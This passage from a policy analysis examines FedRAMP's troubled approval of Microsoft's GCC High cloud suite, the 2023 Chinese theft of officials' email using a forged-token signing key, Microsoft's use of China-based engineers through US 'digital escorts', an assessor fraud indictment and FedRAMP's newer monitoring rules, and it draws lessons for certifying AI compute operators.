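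FedRAMP's Marketplace listed the suite as "in process", and the package reached the program office that April. The assessor and the department had already applied FedRAMP's requirements, so in theory little work remained. But GAO had found that some agency reviews were poor, and FedRAMP, which had approved many of those packages despite missing details, had started to examine packages more closely.

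The reviewers wanted data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and how the provider protects it on the way. A general promise of encryption isn't enough because, for example, a mail server may have to decrypt a message to scan or sort it, and an intruder at that point could read it. FedRAMP therefore needed to know where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted data.

Microsoft said that drawing this for every service was too hard, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper that described its encryption strategy but left out where encryption and decryption happened. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it expected. Microsoft's diagrams still fell short, and one former reviewer said the team never got past Exchange.

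John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the program. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said something was always missing because FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings. He acknowledged that Microsoft might have been incompetent at drawing them. A company spokesperson said providers had to guess how much detail to include. The spokesperson said this caused confusion but did not mean Microsoft was unwilling to be open. The company says it found other ways to share the information, provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible.

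Microsoft's complaint about FedRAMP's unwritten rules is plausible, since other providers have made it too. But the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail, and Microsoft eventually had a template to follow. The lack of a standard could explain a poor first attempt, but it is a weak explanation for three years of poor attempts.

The age of Microsoft's software may help explain the missing diagrams. Microsoft built its cloud partly on decades-old code, and two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers said its own engineers struggled to map its products. Microsoft says that it runs an unusually broad platform, that its products meet federal requirements, and that separating and hardening its systems is ongoing work. If its engineers couldn't trace the data, Microsoft couldn't have been sure that the encryption was complete either, so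 FedRAMP had good reason to worry about the missing diagrams.

### From the end of talks to approval

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole officials' emails from GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government cloud, which FedRAMP had already approved. Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad concluded that the White House would back him if he stood firm, and that FedRAMP would be blamed if hackers broke into any service it had approved.

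That October he told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted approval. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. That is about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so most of the delay was probably spent waiting for answers. A reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem whenever it managed to see inside an opaque part of the system.

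Starting over would have signaled to customers that something was wrong. According to a Justice official, Bergin urged the department to use its influence on Microsoft's behalf. In December 2023, Bergin and Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, met with Conrad. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the work that Justice and the assessor had already done. Two attendees said that Rogers supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says the job had nothing to do with the GCC High decisions, and that she stands by her department's evaluation and thinks FedRAMP wrongly dismissed it.

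Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. In the two services it worked through, the team found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team also found that poor documentation made informed decisions about risk difficult. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it this feedback.

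The team still favored approval with conditions. It reasoned that refusal would affect several agencies already using the suite, and that approval with continued oversight was the "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to read the package carefully and put their questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions.

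In *Built on Trust* (2026), published the same day as the ProPublica story, Microsoft vice president Paul Lorimer called the reporting flawed and said approval had followed an "exhaustive technical review" by authorizing agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. He wrote that Microsoft had supplied extensive material throughout and that FedRAMP routinely approves services with a plan for tracking leftover items. ProPublica also reported that such conditions were not unusual. But Lorimer did not say how many of the suite's services FedRAMP had examined, and if it was two, the review was not exhaustive.

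### Dependence before approval

GCC High spread because FedRAMP let agencies use a service while it was still being reviewed. This was unavoidable on the usual route, because the sponsoring agency made its decision before FedRAMP did. FedRAMP's review of GCC High took four years and eight months. If it had taken a few weeks, FedRAMP would have had only one dependent agency to consider.

Other agencies treated Justice's decision as a sign that the suite met federal standards. The Defense Department required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed the unapproved suite to the contractors on that basis. Boeing and others bought it. When the review stalled, some contractors feared that they were out of compliance, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about it.

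Each new customer made refusal more disruptive. FedRAMP could name the agencies that a refusal would affect, but it could not estimate how much harm an undiscovered weakness might do. Rogers also had a personal stake, because without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official responsible if hackers got in.

A company that can sell during its review has less reason to hurry than one that can't, and FedRAMP set no deadline that would have changed that. There is no evidence that Microsoft dragged out the review to exploit this, and Bergin complained that the delay held back sales.

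There is a reasonable case for the approval. The Justice Department had already authorized the suite, so a refusal by FedRAMP might not have removed it from use, and the department considered it better than the old government-run data centers. The approval also came with conditions and a written warning. But the certificate helped Microsoft win new customers, and any customer that didn't open the package would have missed the warning. A status that let existing customers stay but barred new ones would have protected the agencies FedRAMP was worried about without expanding the risk.

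Compute operators could reach this position faster than Microsoft did. A lab that rents a whole site in one contract, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, has few other places to move its work while chips are scarce, so a certifier that arrived a year later would face heavy pressure to approve the site.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticize the companies paying them, so it encouraged assessors to pass on privately anything they were unwilling to tell a client or put in an official report. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was difficult or even impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment.

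Kratos defends its favorable report on the suite and strongly denies that it would approve a product it had been unable to examine properly. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Kratos says it worked closely with FedRAMP during the review and does not regard those discussions as backchanneling. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and saw no need for any.

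The account of what the firms said in private comes from one anonymous reviewer. FedRAMP's dissatisfaction with Kratos is better established. The program put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

The General Services Administration told ProPublica that paying assessors this way creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It did not respond to questions about the private channel. It said assessors should record problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. That is how the system should work, but FedRAMP's decision to invite private warnings suggests it was not confident that assessors always did so.

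Those warnings also went only to FedRAMP, so an agency reading the assessor's report would not have seen them. If FedRAMP leaves the judgment to agencies, as it increasingly does, the official report has to contain everything the assessor knows.

Bergin also argued that FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so if it didn't trust Kratos's answers, it should have raised that with Kratos instead of Microsoft. But accreditation shows only that a firm is competent in general, and a competent firm can still write a weak report if its client withholds information. FedRAMP's current guidance also contradicts his argument, because it requires the provider and its assessor to satisfy both FedRAMP and the agency when their expectations conflict.

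FedRAMP has also tightened its rules for assessors, who are now told to keep enough distance to challenge a provider's claims and to report disagreements plainly. Under rules from June 2026, an assessor that loses its recognition twice can never regain it (FedRAMP, 2026). These rules raise the penalty for a misleading report, but providers still choose and pay their assessors, so the commercial pressure remains.

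### The Accenture indictment

An assessor can also fail because the provider deceives it. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor, on two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The indictment does not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention itself.

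According to the Justice Department's announcement, *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), Hillmer hid faults in a cloud platform from assessors during audits in 2020 and 2021 and told others to hide them during tests and demonstrations. The platform's customers included the US Army. The wire fraud charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison. Hillmer has pleaded not guilty.

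Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the allegations in more detail in a June 2026 opinion in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*. Prosecutors say the platform's security plans listed measures such as multi-factor authentication and incident response as "fully implemented" when they weren't. They also say presentations to assessors and Army officials in 2021 used outdated diagrams of the system. Prosecutors allege that an outside firm warned Hillmer that more than 100 controls and readiness requirements were not properly in place, and that a colleague warned her repeatedly. According to prosecutors, Kratos had identified the missing controls.

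According to prosecutors, the same firm that FedRAMP considered too soft on Microsoft had found serious faults at another company. The difference may reflect how much access each client gave the firm.

Hillmer's lawyers had asked the court to make prosecutors specify which statements they alleged were false. AliKhan refused on 17 June 2026, finding that Hillmer could prepare a defense from the indictment, the prosecutors' letter and the more than 17 million pages of evidence they had handed over. The case had not yet gone to trial.

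If the allegations are true, paying the assessors from another source would not have helped, because the provider had staged the system they saw. A compute operator could likewise show assessors a well-run data hall while keeping chips elsewhere. Assessors need to choose what they test and check it on the live system.

Criminal law is a slow backstop. The indictment came four years after the alleged conduct ended, and it covers lies, not incomplete answers. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in the GCC High approval. The General Services Administration says it refers credible evidence of materially false statements to investigators. A referral about GCC High would probably end up at the Justice Department, which was also the suite's first government customer.

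### Judging security or supplying information

The argument over GCC High reflects an underlying disagreement about FedRAMP's job. OMB's July 2024 rules called for an expert program able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers, including their encryption. In 2026 the General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies had enough information to decide for themselves. It said FedRAMP had stronger oversight for doing that than in 2020.

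The narrower role has advantages. Agencies know what data they will put into a service, and one that is too weak for court records might be fine for a public website. Agency officials are also legally responsible for the risk. FedRAMP is a small office, and its attempt to validate one large provider's encryption lasted years and ended without an answer.

Eric Mill, who co-wrote the 2024 rules and was a senior official at the General Services Administration when FedRAMP approved GCC High, argues that the public expects more than this when something goes wrong. The narrower role also depends on agencies' own reviews, and GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) gives some further evidence that those reviews fall short. GAO looked at two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The State Department and the Small Business Administration each could not show that they had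 reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for one of their systems. The Transportation Department did everything GAO checked for. The sample is small, and GAO did not examine GCC High.

That audit went to the Senate and House oversight committees and is the closest thing so far to a congressional follow-up. GAO had begun the work in April 2025, so it wasn't a response to ProPublica.

GCC High was a poor fit even for the narrower role. The reviewers complained that they lacked the information needed to make a sound decision, and the agencies received the same incomplete package. An agency that read FedRAMP's warning of "unknown risks" would have had to get answers from Microsoft that FedRAMP had failed to get in years of asking, though FedRAMP could argue that the warning itself was useful.

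A program can combine the two roles by refusing any service that fails a short list of essential requirements, or whose provider won't document it, and leaving agencies to judge the remaining risk. A compute certification would need to do at least that much to be useful to chip exporters and small AI labs.

FedRAMP seems to be moving this way on vulnerabilities, an area where its reviewers had faulted GCC High. In July 2026 Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies (Nextgov, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP (2026) requires every certified service to follow new rules for finding, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities. After 7 March 2027 it plans to revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them, and the rules make no exception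 for services that agencies already depend on.

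## Breaches and undisclosed practices at approved providers

The approval process did not expose two problems at Microsoft. The email theft that hardened FedRAMP's position on GCC High occurred in a service that FedRAMP had already approved. Two years later, reporters found that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, which had also passed government review.

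### The 2023 email theft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs the theft from interviews with 20 organizations, including Microsoft. The board was a panel of federal officials and private security experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

When someone logs in to an online email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the holder in, so anyone who has the key can make their own passes. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

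Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021, so it should have been useless by 2023. But the company still replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The key should also have opened only consumer mailboxes, such as Hotmail accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating its software to tell them apart. Together, these mistakes gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

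The hackers used this access selectively. Microsoft identified 22 victim organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the theft before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

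The rule relied on a log of which applications had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it was a victim. It could not examine the earlier activity itself because Microsoft had not kept those logs for customers on its cheaper license. If State had not bought the premium license and its analysts had not persisted, the theft could have gone on much longer.

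Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses and said in a September 2023 post that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

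### What the approval missed

The hackers broke into a government cloud, GCC, using a key from the sign-in system for Microsoft's consumer accounts. An assessor who examined only the government service could have missed the key because it belonged to a different system.

The board also found that existing federal standards did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys and tokens, so a provider could have met every FedRAMP control and still been exposed to this attack.

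Other large providers had better defenses. Google told the board it records tokens in a database wherever possible, so it can reject any it did not issue. Amazon said it signs each request with a signature that authorizes only that action, and Oracle said each customer has its own keys. These companies compete with Microsoft, so they had reason to present their own systems favorably. Still, Amazon and Google also sell FedRAMP-approved services, so the same approval covered providers with very different protection against a stolen key.

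If an AI lab rents compute and the operator's staff or other customers sign in through a shared identity system, a weakness in that system could expose the lab's model weights. A certification would need to cover every system that can grant access to the servers, including systems the operator built for other purposes.

### What happened to the recommendations

The board made 25 recommendations, four of them directly about FedRAMP. It asked the program to:

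- set a threshold for periodically re-evaluating old approvals, especially for widely used services
- create a technical advisory group
- convene government experts for special reviews of approved services in high-impact cases
- require better logs, and require providers to give them to customers at no extra cost.

The advisory group was created first, in May 2024, according to the White House fact sheet *OMB Releases FedRAMP Guidance to Accelerate the Secure Adoption of Cloud Services* (2024).

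OMB's July 2024 memo, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, only partly backed the re-evaluations and special reviews. It allows friendly specialists to attack a service to find its weaknesses ("red team" tests) at any point during or after approval. It also lets FedRAMP issue its own approval for a service that has become widely used, so that one office oversees it. Both provisions are optional. FedRAMP still presents the memo as its governing authority, but clearing the backlog of new packages in 2025 must have left little time to reopen old ones.

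Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed logs by the time the board reported, but the wider problem with logging continued. *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure*, from CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, lists limited data, short retention periods and inconsistent standards among the obstacles to detecting forged tokens.

The board also asked NIST to improve its catalog of controls. NIST had already added controls for signing keys and tokens in November 2023. A January 2025 executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for cloud providers' keys, and a June order kept that instruction, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*.

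*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) appeared as a draft in December 2025, more than two and a half years after the theft began. It recommends limits on how long providers use a signing key and how much each key gives access to, but providers need not follow it unless a policy or contract requires them to. The comment period ran until 30 January 2026. A certifier that waits for general standards like these could go years without covering a known weakness.

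### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. FedRAMP's rules were looser, requiring providers to show that staff had suitable access permissions and background checks. Microsoft has a global workforce, so it hired "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who carried out the foreign engineers' instructions.

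An engineer in China would file a ticket to take on a maintenance job. A US escort picked up the ticket, met the engineer in a video call, and copied the engineer's commands into the federal system. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges each month. Its January 2025 job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but technical skills were only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said escorts would not notice if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

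Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and that a US employee reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said audit logs and training kept the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has shown that an engineer abused the arrangement, though abuse would have been hard to detect. Erickson said the escorts' main job was to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and they could at least record what happened.

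Accounts differ on whether the government knew. Indy Crowley, who led Microsoft's early talks with officials, said Defense staff had asked who would be working "behind the curtain" and suggested hiring US citizens directly, which he considered too expensive. This suggests some officials had at least thought about the foreign workforce. But John Sherman, the department's chief information officer during the Biden administration, had never heard of the escorts, and a spokesperson for its IT agency could not find anyone who had heard of them.

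ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted to that agency in February 2025. The 125-page plan describes "Escorted Access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. It explains that a screened operator escorts unscreened personnel who need access. It does not mention that the unscreened personnel included foreigners working in other countries, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The agency accepted the plan.

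Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement and the government approved it. That is true of the escorting in general, but the plan did not disclose that engineers in China were involved. Sherman blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". At the Justice Department, the plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers either. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, while a department employee told ProPublica that officials learned of it from the news.

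The assessor, Kratos, did not close the gap in disclosure. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said that its work determines whether controls "are documented accurately", but an accurate description can still omit the fact that matters most to the customer. Kratos did not say whether it knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign.

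Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon cloud systems within days of the story and later ended the practice across its government systems. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation in August 2025 into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code, along with a new outside audit of the escort program. The investigation was still open when ProPublica published its GCC High story in 2026.

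The Pentagon also changed its rules in September 2025, barring staff from adversarial countries and requiring escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*). Providers must also log who escorted whom, the foreign worker's country of origin, and each command. In December, Congress wrote a ban on access from China and other adversarial countries into the annual defense law (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

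These rules cover the Pentagon, not every agency that uses FedRAMP, and they still allow escorted engineers from other foreign countries. A complete ban would be difficult. In *Another Supply Chain Vulnerability* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that making anything "US-only is hard, and often infeasible" because the technology industry is so international. Compute operators could more realistically be required to disclose where everyone with remote access works and who employs them, and to let the customer decide.

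### Incidents outside the approved service

Other attacks on approved providers are easily mistaken for failures of approval, although they hit systems that approval does not ordinarily cover. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence had broken into its corporate email. The hackers also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate this breach but said it deepened its concerns about Microsoft's security. Microsoft was at fault, but the failure was in the systems it uses to run its own business. FedRAMP approves individual services, so its approval would not ordinarily cover those systems, although stolen source code could help an attacker find weaknesses in the approved services.

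Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, by 7 July 2025. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July, according to ProPublica, but the attacks continued. They affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, not the online version. Cloud approval does not cover those copies, and customers were responsible for installing the fixes.

Customers can also cause a breach in an approved service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that the provider usually secures the infrastructure and issues tokens, while the customer decides who gets access and how strictly to check their identity. If an agency gives a former employee's account access to sensitive files and someone steals the password, the provider may have done everything its approval required. Readers could learn little about either the provider or the certifier from a count that combined this case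 with the 2023 theft.

### Whether approval reduces breaches

These cases show that the approval process can miss serious weaknesses in the services it approves. They do not show that approval is useless, because an attack that FedRAMP's requirements stopped, or a flaw that an assessor got a provider to fix before anyone exploited it, would probably not make the news. Most of the cases also involve Microsoft, and the board blamed much of the 2023 theft on the company's security culture.

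A better test would compare breach rates at approved and unapproved providers, but no public count of incidents by provider exists. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, providers don't always publish flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. The board also urged them to report suspected attacks by foreign governments even when no rule required it. FedRAMP's definition of a reportable incident covers only federal data. Some breaches also go undiscovered, especially when customers lack the logs to find them. Better monitoring could therefore make an approved provider look less secure by revealing more of its breaches.

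Approved providers also lack a good comparison group. Agencies must generally use approved services for federal data, so few unapproved clouds hold similar information. Companies that seek approval may already have had better security, or more money to spend on it, than those that don't.

Approved providers are also more attractive targets. The board described cloud companies as high-value targets for foreign governments because one break-in can expose many customers, and government email is an obvious target. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year on unapproved providers and 1,000 on approved ones, and approval cuts the success rate from 10% to 2%. Approved providers would suffer 20 breaches a year and unapproved ones 10, even though approval made each attack five times less likely to succeed.

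Even with good records, serious breaches are too rare to show quickly whether approval reduces them. FedRAMP had about 660 certified services in July 2026. If 2% of similar unapproved services had a serious breach each year and approval halved that rate, there would be about 13 breaches a year among 660 unapproved services and about 7 among 660 approved ones. A gap that size in one year could easily be chance, and it would take roughly three years of data to be reasonably confident that it was real.

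The government could require every cloud provider that sells to it to report serious incidents under one definition, whether or not federal data was involved. Each report would need to include the service's approval status at the time, its number of users, the cause, who discovered the breach, how long discovery took, and whether the fault lay with the provider, the customer or a product outside the approved service. Researchers could then compare a provider's government service with its commercial version, or the same service before and after approval.

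Researchers could also compare services that had just passed FedRAMP's final review with those still in the backlog. Both groups had already satisfied an assessor and a sponsor, so the comparison would measure only what the final review added.

A more direct method is to have the same red team attack a random sample of approved and unapproved services with the same time and budget. This avoids the problem that real attackers prefer some targets, and it needs far fewer years of data. The difference could still reflect the kind of company that seeks approval, so the team would ideally test the same services before and after approval. A red team might have found the old signing key, but probably not the escorts, because engineers in China could send commands to Pentagon systems without anyone breaking in. An auditor would have had to check who was on the other end of the maintenance calls to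 find that.

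## What monitoring after approval achieves

Continuous monitoring is meant to catch lapses like Microsoft's failure to retire an old signing key, which made the 2023 email theft possible. In 2025 and 2026, FedRAMP criticized its traditional monitoring approach as both too burdensome and too weak, and began to replace it.

### The traditional cycle

Under Rev5, a provider scanned its systems for flaws every month and reported the results to the agencies that used its service. It recorded each unfixed flaw, with a deadline, in its plan of action and milestones, a running list it had started during its first assessment. RegScale, which sells compliance software, puts the deadline for high-risk flaws at 30 days. An assessor retested the service every year, and an agency official had to approve each significant change before the provider made it.

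A flaw that appeared just after one scan could therefore stay open for about two months, with 30 days until the next scan and another 30 until the deadline. In June 2026 FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning insufficient. The scans were also narrow. According to *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), FedRAMP's older guidance generally covered only the kind of flaw listed in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, which doesn't include problems such as a signing key that is years overdue for retirement.

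Nine months earlier, FedRAMP had complained that providers were overwhelmed by "unreasonable continuous monitoring expectations". It called the lists of unfixed flaws expensive and confusing, and said providers had to write special reports for government customers. FedRAMP was promoting a replacement at the time, so it had reason to criticize the old system harshly. But both complaints can be true, because providers spent a lot of effort reporting on fairly shallow checks.

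Agencies were the main readers of the monthly reports. Reading every report for each of the 1,478 uses of FedRAMP approvals that GAO counted would have meant more than 17,000 readings a year, many of them of the same documents. The Alliance for Digital Innovation told FedRAMP in 2024 that some agencies relied on other departments to do the monitoring, and GAO later found two agencies that could not show they had reviewed the reports for a system they used. FedRAMP doesn't read all the reports itself to cover for agencies that don't. FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* tells providers to inform their agencies before changing how they report, and not to email FedRAMP about it.

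### Emails that nobody answered

On 26 September 2025 FedRAMP emailed every approved provider about an emergency directive from CISA, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025). Hackers might have compromised certain Cisco network devices, and providers had to check theirs. FedRAMP used the security addresses that providers had listed on its Marketplace, but many messages never reached anyone who could act. In a proposal three days later, FedRAMP explained that some providers had let their contact details lapse and others accepted messages only through a customer portal that required registration.

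These failures mattered because FedRAMP collects providers' answers for the government in such emergencies and passes them on. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* tells agencies not to contact certified providers directly. If a provider's inbox is broken, its agency customers may wait for an answer that never arrives.

The new rules took effect on 5 January 2026 and required providers to keep a working address that reached a senior security official. FedRAMP would test the address every quarter. It planned to raise the penalties in steps: public notice in March, removal from the Marketplace in May, and a three-month ban on relisting from July.

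FedRAMP sent its first emergency test message to 635 services on 9 March, and 80% replied. About 127 did not, although FedRAMP had announced the test dates almost three weeks in advance. Services at the High level did somewhat better, with 88% replying, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). FedRAMP concluded that the system was "working as intended". That is a generous reading given how many services did not reply, though the test was meant to identify services that would not respond.

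FedRAMP described the July test as the third, but its public notices and changelog list no result for a second. The only emergency message they show between March and July is a real one from 23 April, about malware on Cisco firewalls. FedRAMP may have counted it as that quarter's test.

By July the grace period had ended, and FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) required a response within a week. The full notice warned that failure to respond would lead to revocation. This time 652 of 662 services responded.

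### What happened to the ten silent services

FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten services that had not replied. Seven were in Class C, and the ten included products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Aruba Networks. Their providers had until 4 August to send a corrective action plan, which is a written commitment to fix a problem by a set date. Otherwise FedRAMP would revoke their certification the next day. FedRAMP also asked for plans from providers that had replied late, and told agencies about them without naming them publicly.

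It is unclear what happened to the ten. FedRAMP had not announced the outcome by 1 December 2026, and its changelog recorded no revocations among them through mid-November. Since July the Marketplace has had a status for certified services in remediation and a history of each certificate, so an agency can look up a service it uses. But other providers can't easily tell whether FedRAMP carried out its threat, which will affect how seriously they take the next one.

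### What the tests measured

The threat of revocation probably did much to raise the response rate, but in July FedRAMP also sent four rounds of reminders, searched its files for other contacts and asked agency customers to help. Providers had also been through a practice run in March and a real emergency in April. The results show that nearly all providers will meet a cheap, simple requirement when FedRAMP checks compliance directly and attaches a penalty, but not how much the penalty contributed or whether it would work for a requirement that costs millions of dollars to meet.

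The tests also gave providers far more time than they get in a real emergency. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave providers two days in February to update affected equipment and report back. In April, FedRAMP (2026) told providers with affected firewalls and no sign of a break-in to install updates by the end of the next day. They also had to unplug the devices within six days, because the malware could survive an ordinary restart. A provider that takes six days to answer a test email would pass the test but miss both update deadlines.

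A reply is also weak evidence of security. Microsoft could have answered every test promptly while its old signing key still worked. In March FedRAMP also asked providers about a new requirement to publish guidance on secure settings, and 91% of those who replied said they already met it. FedRAMP presented this figure as self-reported and unverified. In the test it announced in November, FedRAMP will similarly ask providers about their progress on its new vulnerability rules.

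Still, the exercise found more than a hundred unreachable services with very little effort. A certifier of compute operators could start the same kind of test on its first day.

### The new rules on vulnerabilities

FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, mandatory from 7 December 2026, define vulnerabilities to include much more than the old scans covered. Providers must look for weaknesses through scanning, penetration tests, outside reports, supply chain monitoring and other methods. An outdated statement about a control counts as a vulnerability, as does a failure in the process for finding vulnerabilities.

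The provider then judges whether an attacker could plausibly exploit each flaw, whether data from the internet can reach it, and how much harm this would do to agencies. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets the scale for harm, from N0 (almost no chance of any effect) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency). The target for reducing the risk depends on these three judgments and on the service's class. The table shows some of the targets for flaws that an attacker could plausibly exploit.

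| Expected harm and exposure | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debilitating for several agencies, reachable from the internet | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Debilitating for several agencies, not reachable | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| Disruptive for one agency, reachable | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| Narrow effects, reachable | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

The timeframe for reducing the risk starts when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw. For a Class C service, FedRAMP recommends checking samples of similar machines every three days and evaluating each flaw within five days. In the worst case in the table, a provider that follows this advice would reduce the risk within about ten days of the flaw appearing, compared with two months under the old cycle.

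Under FedRAMP's rules, providers "should" meet the times in the table but aren't required to. They "must", however, report any flaw that is overdue or likely to become so, and explain why. Rev5 services in Classes C and D must verify the state of their machines at least once a month, the same interval as the scans that FedRAMP called insufficient. FedRAMP 20x, which already relies on automated checks of its Key Security Indicators, requires Class C services to do this every three days.

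Providers can also meet a flaw's target by reducing the possible harm to a lower level, for example by blocking the traffic that would trigger the flaw. They then work to the slower target for that level, which is sensible when a full repair takes weeks. If a provider has not fully dealt with a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as accepted and explain why. Providers should fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting by CISA's own deadlines, even if they have already blocked the attack.

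Providers must send agencies a readable report on all this every month. There is also a broader certification report every three months, and FedRAMP recommends that providers meet with agencies to discuss it three to ten business days later.

### Notice instead of permission for changes

FedRAMP is also dropping the requirement that agencies approve each significant change, which used to take 4 to 12 months. OMB's 2024 rules had told it to let providers make changes at their own pace. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much they could affect security:

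- Routine changes, such as ordinary software updates or adding capacity, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as swapping one database product for a similar one, need a notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes.
- Transformative changes, such as moving large amounts of federal data to another data center, need a notice 30 business days before work starts and another 10 business days before. The provider reports again when it finishes and when it has verified the result.

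In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and send the paperwork later. In February, FedRAMP (2026) hoped most Rev5 providers would switch to this system by the end of the year. It becomes mandatory for them in January 2027, with a grace period until June.

Agencies lose their power to block a change, but they can still stop using the service. FedRAMP can also require a particular provider to seek approval in advance as part of a corrective action plan, so prior approval becomes a penalty for providers that have raised concerns. This arrangement would suit compute operators. If a new generation of chips counted as a transformative change, the operator would have to give about six weeks' notice, which it could do while waiting for delivery.

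Providers classify their own changes, which is a risk because a provider in a hurry has a reason to call a transformative change adaptive. FedRAMP requires providers to record these decisions and produce the records on request, but this helps only if someone requests them.

### Whether monitoring caught intrusions or sped up repairs

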